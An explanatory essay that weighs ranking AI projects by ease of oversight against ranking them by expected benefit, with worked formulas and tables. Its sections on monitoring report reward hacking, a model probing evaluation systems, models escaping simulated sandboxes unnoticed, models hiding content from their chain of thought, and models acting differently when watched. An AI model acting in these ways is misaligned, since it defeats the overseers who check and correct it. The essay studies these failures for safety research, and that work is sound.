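# Should AI developers rank their goals by ease of oversight rather than by expected benefit?

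## The choice developers face

Companies that build advanced AI systems have limited money, computing power and skilled staff, so they have to decide what to build first. Suppose one of them has enough computing power for a single large training project. It could train an autonomous research agent, a program that takes a broad goal, such as making the company's next model cheaper to run, then plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and reports its conclusions days later. Or it could train a narrower system that produces only mathematical proofs, each of which a separate program can check line by line. The agent might be worth far more, but the company would find it much harder to tell whether its work was sound, or to undo the effects if it wasn't.

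One proposal, called oversight ranking here, is that developers should rank projects by how easily people can oversee the resulting system. They would then build a proof system before an agent, even if they expect more benefit from the agent. The rival view is that developers should rank projects by expected benefit and treat poor oversight as one possible source of loss among others.

Oversight here means people's ability, with or without tools, to see, judge and change what an AI system does. It includes checking results, watching the process that produces them and correcting the system after a mistake.

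To calculate a project's expected benefit, a developer multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, counting losses as negative numbers. In an invented example, the research agent has a 50% chance of producing 100 units of value, a 45% chance of producing 10, and a 5% chance of causing an accident with a loss of 200. Its expected benefit is 50 + 4.5 − 10, or 44.5. The proof system has an 80% chance of producing 30 units and otherwise produces nothing, so its expected benefit is 24. A developer that ranks by expected benefit picks the agent, because 44.5 already accounts for the possible accident. Ranking by ease of oversight leads to the proof system instead, and would do so even if the agent's expected benefit were 400.

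Ranking goals by expected benefit requires deciding whose benefit to count. A company might count only its own revenue, or it might count the gains and harms to everyone its systems affect. The two totals can differ widely, because a company rarely pays the full cost of an accident that hurts other people. In many projects, ranking by benefit doesn't conflict with ranking by ease of oversight, since both put a system first if it is the most valuable and the easiest to oversee.

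### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment in an enormous body of text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can handle grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, without anyone having programmed these in by hand.

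In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed". Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a finished network, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they cannot fully describe how the whole network works. Pachocki calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and writes that their results sometimes surprise the company. This is a large part of why oversight is difficult. An engineer can read an ordinary program's code to learn why it did something, but a neural network has no equivalent code to read.

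Developers next use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores higher. To score a programming task, the developer can run the model's code against a set of tests, and for a mathematics problem it can compare the answer with a known one. A proposed line of research has no such test, or only a slow one, so the developer relies on ratings from people or another AI model. Developers use similar ratings to reward models for following written principles. Scaling up reinforcement learning has also produced models that reason at length in a chain of thought, which is text the model writes before it acts or answers.

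The source of the score affects which abilities improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress has recently sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted and where software can check answers. Its researchers caution that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Finally, the developer releases the model, increasingly as an agent. Software connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line, or to a company's files. The model writes an instruction, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. This loop can run for hours, and an agent can start other agents to work on parts of the job. A user can often read a chatbot's mistaken answer and ignore it, but an agent may mistakenly delete files before anyone checks its work.

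### Where developers set priorities

Developers choose between expected benefit and ease of oversight at four levels. The first and broadest is research direction, or which abilities to pursue. The second is model design, including the network's structure, which affects how much of the model's reasoning passes through readable text and how much stays in internal numbers. The third is training targets, which determine the tasks the model practises and what earns a high score. For example, a developer that scores the written reasoning as well as the result may teach the model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. The fourth is the product, where the developer decides which tools an agent gets, how long it may run alone, and whether it needs a person's approval before it spends money or changes important files.

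The levels are partly independent. A company could pursue automated research, which sounds like the harder direction to oversee, and still sell an agent that stops for approval at every step. It could also build a narrow product on a model whose reasoning nobody can read. But some levels are easier to change late than others. Adding an approval step to a product might take days, whereas a new network structure can mean repeating most of the training. A developer that doesn't consider oversight until the product level has already made many of the choices that affect it.

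AI developers usually divide responsibility in similar ways. Executives and senior scientists set directions and allocate computing power, research teams work out designs and training targets, and product teams decide on features and permissions. AI systems now do much of the work that follows from these decisions but make few of the decisions themselves. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the company's agents write.

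Developers normally rank their goals for several reasons. They expect revenue from systems that customers will pay for. They also value capability, since a company that falls behind may lose staff, customers and influence. Their stated missions matter too, and some goals seem to them more urgent than others. Pachocki's account of OpenAI's priorities combines several of these motives. The company believes it could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but it puts automated AI research first. Pachocki sees this as the only way to stay at the frontier. He also considers it urgent because an automated researcher could work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do the right thing by human standards. He regards automated research, together with keeping people involved in it, as by far the most pressing of OpenAI's three stated priorities. The other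 two are the benefits of science and economic growth, and a personal AI for everyone.

All of these motives are rough estimates of expected benefit, though they differ in what counts as a benefit. Such an estimate can include ease of oversight, since a system that nobody can control may cause large losses. If developers ranked goals by ease of oversight, they would consider it first and the estimate of benefit second.

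The order also matters because computing power moves easily from one project to another. In August 2026, after new security restrictions on OpenAI's Astra models, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2% in a week. OpenAI reported that other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. A developer that ranks one project lower will generally run something else on the same machines, so any assessment of the rule has to consider both the work it holds back and the work that replaces it.

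### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Until recently, a person could read most of what a model produced in one sitting. Progress since then is usually measured by the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and then giving the same tasks to models. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three eight-hour working days, for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure is doubling about every 3.6 months.

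The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 minutes much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

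The figures are much lower for real research, which is messier than a test with a known answer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using a stricter standard of 80% success. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which Naam says is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (roughly 9 minutes). OpenAI's agents do better under a looser standard. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that, without human help, they complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

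These numbers can be reconciled, since a model may finish nearly half of its three-hour tasks and still be dependable only on jobs of a few minutes. This complicates oversight, because the model is useful enough that people want to hand it long tasks but wrong often enough that somebody needs to check the results. Models are also weaker on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

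AI now produces more work than the available people can check. It writes most of the leading developers' code and does a growing share of their research. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. At the agents' pace, staff would need more than three days to follow each day's output. People still had to step in on many tasks. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI believes it already has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher, roughly like the agent in the opening example, by March 2028.

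Progress may be speeding up as a result. METR studied internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't examine most of the basis for this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's reason, which was that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

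Forecasters have still taken the estimate seriously. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think an AI system able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are even roughly right, developers are now deciding which systems will do much of the later research and how much of it people will be able to follow. Pachocki, who wants to keep people involved, also reports that OpenAI's main method of monitoring its models, reading their chains of thought, is becoming less reliable.

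### What has to be settled first

Whether oversight should come first depends on several things that people can argue about separately:

- What makes one system easier to oversee than another, and can anyone measure it well enough to put projects in order? Results may be easy to check even when nobody can follow the process that produced them.
- How strict should the rule be? A small gain in oversight might have to outweigh any loss of benefit, or projects might only have to reach some minimum level.
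- How far wrong do developers' estimates of benefit tend to be, and which of the possible mistakes could nobody undo?
- Are there designs that people can oversee more easily and that still do the work? What do they cost in performance, computing power and time?
- Does the rule push developers away from the most important research, including research on making AI safe, because that research is hard to check?
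- If one developer adopts the rule and its competitors don't, does the world get safer systems, or does the careful developer just lose its place at the frontier?
- What have developers actually done when the more promising system was the harder one to oversee?

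## Verifying results, monitoring the process and correcting the system

The research agent from the opening example is harder to check than the proof system, and its mistakes are harder to undo, but people can read its log while it works. So "easy to oversee" covers at least three properties, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

Verifiability is how reliably and easily people or machines can check whether a system's result is correct. A check can fail by passing a bad result or rejecting a good one. A proof checker very rarely does either, and it takes little effort to run. The only real check on a business strategy may be to follow it for two years and look at the accounts.

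Monitorability is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a system's reasoning, its actions or the activity inside its network. The observer can do this without knowing the right answer to a problem, for example by noticing that an agent is copying from an answer key. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, gives the term a slightly wider meaning that includes honest mistakes. The observer is often another AI model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to review another's actions and reasoning.

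Researchers can measure this property to some extent. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three kinds of test. In the first, researchers change a model's task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the hint affected the answer. In the second, they ask the monitor which of several methods the model used. In the third, they ask it whether the result has some property, such as relying on a cheat.

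Correctability is how quickly, cheaply and fully people can change a system, or undo its effects, after finding a mistake. Switching a model off may take seconds, while retraining it may take weeks, and some of its effects may be permanent. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. An investigator can establish exactly what an agent did and still be unable to undo the damage.

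Containment is easy to confuse with verification, monitoring and correction. It means restricting what a system can reach, for example by running it in an isolated environment with no internet access. This limits the damage the system can do but doesn't reveal what it is doing. After agents in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests took sustained action against real people, well outside their task, staff tightened the controls on internet access and separately began monitoring evaluations in real time (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

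Alignment concerns whether a system tries to do the right thing. A well-aligned model can still make mistakes that nobody notices, and a badly aligned one may be easy to watch and switch off. Developers can't yet guarantee that their models are aligned, which is a large part of why they need oversight.

### How five systems compare

The table ranks five systems on each property, from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest). The ranks are judgments about a typical version of each system, and a different design could change them.

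| System | Verifiability | Monitorability | Correctability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof system with unreadable reasoning | 1: a program checks every step | 5: nobody can follow how the system found the proof | 1: people discard a bad proof |
| Readable agent that takes irreversible actions | 2: staff compare the outcome with their instructions | 1: the log holds both reasoning and actions | 5: nobody can recover the money or files |
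| Medical adviser whose errors show years later | 4: doctors wait years for the outcome | 2: doctors can read the reasons, but an honest error may look like sound advice | 4: the developer can fix the model but not the patients' health |
| Persuasive chatbot | 5: no agreed test separates good persuasion from bad | 3: the conversations are on record, but manipulation can look like help | 3: the developer can change the model and warn users, but some will keep their new beliefs |
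| Automated AI researcher | 3: some results take hours to check, others months | 4: people can't read all its work, and much of its thinking may stay unwritten | 2: staff can withdraw code and retrain models, at a price, while the work is still in-house |

The proof system ranks first for verifying results and correcting the system, but last for monitoring the process. Its low monitorability hardly matters as long as its output goes only to the checker, which rejects a flawed proof regardless of the reasoning behind it. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. For the agent, a readable log helps little if the payment clears before anyone reads it.

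The medical adviser is a harder case. A monitor might read all of its reasoning and find nothing wrong, because the error is in the medical knowledge, not the model's conduct. The developer could correct the model within days of learning about the error, but might not learn about it until thousands of patients had followed the advice.

To combine the three columns into one ranking, a developer has to decide how much each property counts. An unweighted average puts the proof system first, at 2.3, and the agent second, at 2.7. If monitorability counts double, the agent comes first, even though nobody can undo its mistakes. Averaging lets a strength on one property hide a serious weakness on another, and the right weights probably depend on what the system is for.

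### Tasks that a machine can score

Developers already favour one of the three properties, verifiability, though mostly because it makes training easier. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's attempts at a task. The model might attempt a programming problem eight times, and the program gives 1 to each attempt that passes its tests and 0 to the rest. If all eight fail, training has no success to reinforce, so developers look for tasks that the model solves some of the time. Nobody has to read the attempts, so developers can repeat the process on an enormous scale.

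*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes this as common practice for producing reasoning models, usually after a warm-up stage in which the model learns from long worked examples. Researchers have studied how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks, and results so far are uneven.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher who led early work on chain of thought, gave the pattern a name in a July 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable in this sense:

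- People agree on what a good answer is.
- Checking an answer takes seconds.
- A developer can check many answers at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the answer.
- The check can grade answers to the same problem from better to worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

This is a rule of thumb, and Wei didn't measure the proportion. It fits Epoch AI's finding on programming and mathematics fairly well. Pachocki writes that current algorithms generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Wei adds that people can make a task more verifiable in advance, for example by writing an answer key or a set of tests.

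This doesn't mean that ordinary training incentives already lead developers towards systems people can oversee. Breaking into a computer, for example, is also very easy to verify, because a program can confirm at once whether the attacker obtained a secret file. A developer that ranked projects by verifiability alone would put automated hacking near the top, although its effects are among the hardest to contain or undo.

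A score can also rise without the work getting any better. Suppose a model solves 500 of 1,000 programming tasks. All 500 correct programs pass the tests, but so do 50 of the incorrect ones. The model scores 55%, and one in eleven of the accepted programs is wrong. Further training then strengthens whatever tricks the tests miss, until 300 of the incorrect programs pass. The score is now 80%, but the model still solves only 500 tasks, and three in eight of the accepted programs are wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking. Someone who sees only the score will think the model has improved a great deal.

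In July 2026 AISI described an extreme case in which staff had accidentally misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A program could have correctly scored the test as a failure without detecting that the model was probing the systems around it.

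Most of these scores also exist only in training. When a customer gives an agent a new task, there is usually no answer key, so the developer needs another way to find out whether the agent is doing what the customer wanted.

### How written reasoning became a means of oversight

Reading a model's chain of thought has become one of the main ways to monitor its reasoning, partly by luck. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) recalled that ten years earlier researchers had expected agents to reason in long lists of numbers that nobody could read. They would have had to judge such agents by behaviour alone. Instead, developers ended up with models that learned from human language and reason in it before they act.

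*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, gave two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. The first is that on hard enough tasks, a model has to write its reasoning down. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, networks that pass information upwards through a fixed stack of layers, and the number of layers limits how many consecutive steps of reasoning fit into one pass. To go further, the model writes out text that enters the bottom of the stack on the next pass, so the text serves as working memory, like the paper in long division. The second reason is that models often write their reasoning down even on easier tasks, where they could manage without it.

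Training also mostly avoided putting direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually scores only the final answer, so a model gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look acceptable. Researchers have found models writing "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, largely to avoid pressure to supervise that reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

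Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile. The relevant reasoning may not all appear in the text, and some harmful acts need very little reasoning. They also saw four ways to lose what visibility there was:

- Heavier training on outcomes could make the text drift away from ordinary English.
- Developers could grade the reasoning directly.
- Grading the answers could affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same network writes both.
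- New architectures could let models reason at length in internal numbers.

They advised developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and use them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version of the model. But they did not put oversight ahead of everything else. They thought a developer might reasonably accept a small loss in monitorability if grading the reasoning made a model much better aligned.

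### Why monitoring is getting harder

Pachocki gives three reasons why chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable. One is that agents now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, and it's hard to do so without also shaping the reasoning around them.

A small training run at Google, unconnected to any production model, shows what such pressure can do. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose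 from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer that counted only the mentions would have thought the penalty was working. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

The damage may depend on how much grading takes place. OpenAI also graded some models' reasoning by accident, and its researchers concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected how well the models could be monitored. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry about releasing the affected models. Nobody yet seems to know how much of this grading a model can undergo before its reasoning stops being useful to a monitor.

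Pachocki's next cause is that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. The evidence on this changed within a year. In the 2025 talk, Korbak said that models often failed to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI also found that models had little control of this kind. Larger models had somewhat more, but it fell quickly with further training after pretraining and with more time to think, which was reassuring. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. Differences between models and training methods may explain the change. Either way, a developer that had relied on the March result would have needed to reconsider by the end of the year.

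AISI's December tests support the same conclusion. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning. They still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words, and the tests covered only models explicitly told to do it. Measurement can also come after a model's release. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model current in October 2026, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist.

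The last cause is that models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (CoT stands for chain of thought) covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, models like GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. That length of time had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

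OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to have broken the trend. In AISI's mathematics tests, it solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. No earlier model in the tests had got beyond about 6 minutes. At one doubling a year, a rise of that size would take about 2.7 years, but it came in a single model generation. The comparison is rough because Redwood Research and AISI used different questions.

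OpenAI's November study links the ability to reason without a chain of thought to better pretraining and to some changes in architecture. The study measured pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and found that models with lower perplexity were better at this kind of reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this relationship. This is awkward for developers, because the purpose of pretraining is to improve prediction. They could keep more of the reasoning readable by giving up some performance, a tradeoff sometimes called the monitorability tax, but general progress will tend to make this harder. In safety documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models.

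Monitoring a model's actions instead of what it writes is only partly effective. AISI had models try to escape from simulated isolated environments while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environments, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it actually made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Another recent model, whose developer AISI didn't name, did so in 32%.

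The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused the task, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. When an escape required the most complicated actions, the monitor almost always caught it. Even so, the increase over earlier models is large, and it occurred under a form of monitoring that doesn't depend on readable reasoning.

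Some models also behave differently when they detect a test or a monitor, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

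Further training can counter this decline in some models. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model more when its reasoning makes its output easier to predict. This stage needs no monitor, so the model doesn't practise getting past one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable after other kinds of training. It is unclear whether it would help a model like Astra as much, since a model that barely needs written reasoning can leave important steps out of it. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but its researchers see no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

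### How long a ranking lasts

Ease of oversight depends on which model is used, for what, and when. Suppose a developer approved an agent in early 2026 partly because its model could solve only six-minute problems without written reasoning. The model would have had to write out any long plan, and a monitor could have found it there. That argument would no longer hold if the developer replaced the model with Astra, even if the agent kept the same tools and permissions.

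Large training projects make this even harder because they can take months, and the developer has to rank them before there is a model to test. The ranking therefore depends on a forecast of monitorability, and the reversal between OpenAI's March and November findings suggests that such forecasts can go wrong quickly. Tests during training help, but by then the developer may have spent much of the money.

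The other properties also change, sometimes for the better. When mathematicians translate a field into a form that a computer can check, verifying a result may take minutes instead of the months a referee once needed. Correctability probably tends to fall after release, as customers build a system into their work and developers train other models on its output. The automated AI researcher ranks second on correctability in the table only while its work stays inside the company. If later models depended on its methods, a mistake could mean retraining all of them.

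A developer that ranks projects by ease of oversight would therefore have to redo the ranking with every new model, and again before any large change in training, tools or use. Some of the measurements need little computing power, such as Redwood Research's test of reasoning without a chain of thought, and the group wants AI companies to track the results. Correctability is harder to measure in advance, because a developer can rehearse switching a model off but not undoing harm to a patient.

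## Four versions of the ranking rule

Suppose a developer has one up-to-date list of its projects in order of ease of oversight and another in order of expected benefit. When the lists disagree, the developer needs a rule for combining them. People who want oversight to "come first" could have any of these in mind:

- Strict priority: the developer picks the project that is easiest to oversee, and considers benefit only if two projects are equally easy.
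- A minimum bar: the developer rejects every project below a set level of oversight, then picks the most beneficial of the rest.
- A weight: the developer gives each project points for oversight as well as for benefit, and picks the highest total.
- A tie-breaker: the developer picks the most beneficial project, and considers oversight only if two projects are equally beneficial.

Strict priority is oversight ranking in the full sense. The tie-breaker is really a way of ranking by expected benefit, with one small exception.

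### What each rule forbids

Under strict priority, a developer may not choose a system if another one on the list is even slightly easier to oversee. Philosophers call this lexical priority because dictionaries order words this way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. The rule can give absurd results. Suppose a developer could build either a program that converts recipes to metric units or a system that finds a cure for a common cancer, and the cure is only slightly harder to check than the recipes. Strict priority ranks the recipe program first. Taken literally, it ranks building nothing above both, because building nothing requires no oversight.

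Two measurements of oversight are almost never exactly equal, so a developer that followed this rule strictly would hardly ever consider benefit. It could ignore small differences, but then it might not get a consistent ranking. Suppose staff would catch 90% of system X's mistakes, 93% of Y's and 96% of Z's. X is worth 30 units of benefit, Y 20 and Z 10, and the developer ignores differences of up to five percentage points. X ranks above Y and Y above Z, because each pair is close enough for benefit to decide. But Z ranks above X, because a six-point gap is too large to ignore. Fixed bands, such as 90–95% and 95–100%, would remove this circle, but they would also separate systems at 94.9% and 95.1%.

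A minimum bar forbids every project below the chosen level, even one worth a thousand times more than anything above it. The cancer system would probably pass, so this rule avoids the worst results of strict priority. It typically fails near the bar, where a team whose system just misses has a strong incentive to find a more generous way to measure it, and a team whose system just passes has less reason to improve its oversight further. A single bar also applies the same standard whatever the stakes, though a detection rate that is ample for a recipe program may be far too low for an agent that can order laboratory supplies.

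Giving oversight a weight doesn't rule out any project. A developer might award up to 20 points for oversight and add them to the expected benefit, so that a project with poor oversight needs more benefit to win. But the claimed benefit has no upper limit, so 20 points will hardly matter if a team says its agent will produce 1,000 points of benefit.

The tie-breaker applies only when two systems have equal expected benefit, and it requires the developer to choose the one that is easier to oversee. It never lowers expected benefit, but exact ties are so rare that it would seldom change a decision. It becomes a much stronger rule if the developer's estimates are so rough that many systems count as tied.

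### Putting a number on oversight

A simple formula makes it easier to compare the rules:

V = (1 − q)B − q[(1 − r)L + rC]

V is the project's expected benefit, with losses included. The other letters stand for:

- B, the benefit if the system behaves acceptably
- q, the chance that it seriously misbehaves
- r, the chance that people catch the misbehaviour and correct it in time
- L, the loss if they don't
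- C, the cost if they do, such as lost working time and retraining

With probability 1 − q, the system behaves as intended and the developer gets the benefit B. With probability q, it misbehaves and produces no benefit. The result is then the smaller loss C if people step in soon enough, and the large loss L if they don't.

Ease of oversight enters the formula mainly through r, which depends on somebody noticing the problem, deciding to act and then stopping or reversing the damage. Suppose a monitor detects 62.5% of an agent's serious misbehaviour, and staff correct 80% of what it detects. Then r is 0.625 × 0.8, or 0.5. Faster action can raise only the 80%. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Even if such a system let staff correct everything the monitor detected, r would rise only to 0.625, because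 they still couldn't correct what it missed.

Suppose an agent has a benefit of 100 and an r of 0.5, while a system whose work is easier to check has a benefit of 50 and an r of 0.95. Both have a 10% chance of seriously misbehaving, and the harm is 10 if people correct the problem in time.

If the loss L is 200, the agent's value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × (0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 10), which comes to 79.5. The same calculation gives 43.05 for the checkable system. At a loss of 1,000 the two are almost level, at 39.5 and 39.05, and the checkable system is ahead once the loss exceeds 1,010. At a loss of 2,000 the agent's value is −10.5, which is worse than building nothing, while the checkable system is still worth 34.05.

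The larger loss reduces the agent's value more because people miss half of its serious misbehaviour, but only one case in twenty of the checkable system's. Each extra unit of L lowers the agent's value by 0.05 and the checkable system's by 0.005.

### What the rules pick

The table shows what a developer would choose under each rule. Most of the rules need a further number to be applied. The minimum bar appears twice, with a required r of 0.9 and of 0.4. The weight is 20 points multiplied by r, and the tie-breaker treats values within one unit of each other as equal.

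| Rule | L = 200 | L = 1,000 | L = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit alone | Agent | Agent | Checkable system |
| Strict priority | Checkable system | Checkable system | Checkable system |
| Minimum bar, r at least 0.9 | Checkable system | Checkable system | Checkable system |
| Minimum bar, r at least 0.4 | Agent | Agent | Checkable system |
| Weight of 20 points | Agent | Checkable system | Checkable system |
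| Tie-breaker, within 1 unit | Agent | Checkable system | Checkable system |

All four versions of the rule lead to the same choice when the possible loss is 2,000. When it is 200, strict priority and the high bar lead the developer to give up 36.45 units of value for better oversight. The low bar doesn't change the developer's choice, so the level of a bar can matter more than whether the developer has one.

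The weight and the tie-breaker give the same answers here, but for different reasons. The weight gives the agent 10 points and the checkable system 19, which lowers the loss at which the developer switches to the checkable system from 1,010 to 810. A weight of 101 points would lower it to zero, so the developer would choose the checkable system at any loss. The tie-breaker changes the choice only for losses from about 988 up to 1,010. If it applied only to exact ties, the developer would pick the agent at a loss of 1,000.

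A developer could also cap risk instead of requiring a minimum r. The expected loss from uncorrected misbehaviour is q(1 − r)L, which at the three levels of L is 10, 50 and 100 units for the agent and 1, 5 and 10 for the checkable system. If the developer accepts no more than 10 units, the agent passes when L is 200 and fails at the two higher levels, while the checkable system always passes. This cap takes the stakes into account, but it no longer guarantees any oversight. A system with a 1% chance of misbehaving would pass when L is 1,000 even if nobody could catch it.

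### Why the dispute is about the calculation

A complete calculation of expected benefit already includes the value of oversight. In the formula, raising r by one percentage point adds q(L − C)/100 to a project's value. For a system with the agent's numbers, that is 0.19 units at a loss of 200 and 1.99 units at a loss of 2,000. By this measure, better oversight is worth more when the stakes or the chance of misbehaviour are higher, and worth nothing if the system never misbehaves.

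This is the main argument against having a special rule. A developer that trusts its numbers can put them in the formula and choose the higher value. If it also adds points for oversight, it counts the same advantage twice. Strict priority is even harder for such a developer to defend, because when the loss is 200, it would give up 36.45 units to avoid a risk it had already subtracted.

Supporters of oversight ranking have to argue that the calculation is incomplete or unreliable. It is certainly incomplete, because it covers a single project and leaves out how seeing why one system failed helps staff build the next one better. A modest weight for oversight could make up for this omission, although there is no obvious way to set its size.

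The larger issue is how reliable the estimates are. A developer can estimate B from the price customers pay for similar systems, but it has no long record of automated AI researchers to estimate q from, and L may describe an accident that has never happened. An estimate of r can also go out of date within one model generation, as AISI's escape tests suggest. The formula can't settle whether the errors usually favour the more ambitious project, or how much it matters that some mistakes are permanent.

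### Losses that fall on other people

Even a developer with perfect estimates might choose the wrong system from the public's point of view. Suppose the loss is 2,000, but the developer would bear only a tenth of it. The rest would fall on others, such as people whose data the agent exposes or hospitals whose computers it disables. The developer keeps the whole benefit and pays the whole cost of any correction.

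The developer counts only its own loss of 200, so it values the agent at 79.5 and the checkable system at 43.05, and it builds the agent. For society as a whole, the agent is worth −10.5 and the checkable system 34.05. The checkable system is therefore better for society, and building neither is better than building the agent. The developer made no mistake in its arithmetic or forecasts, but it left out 1,800 units of other people's losses.

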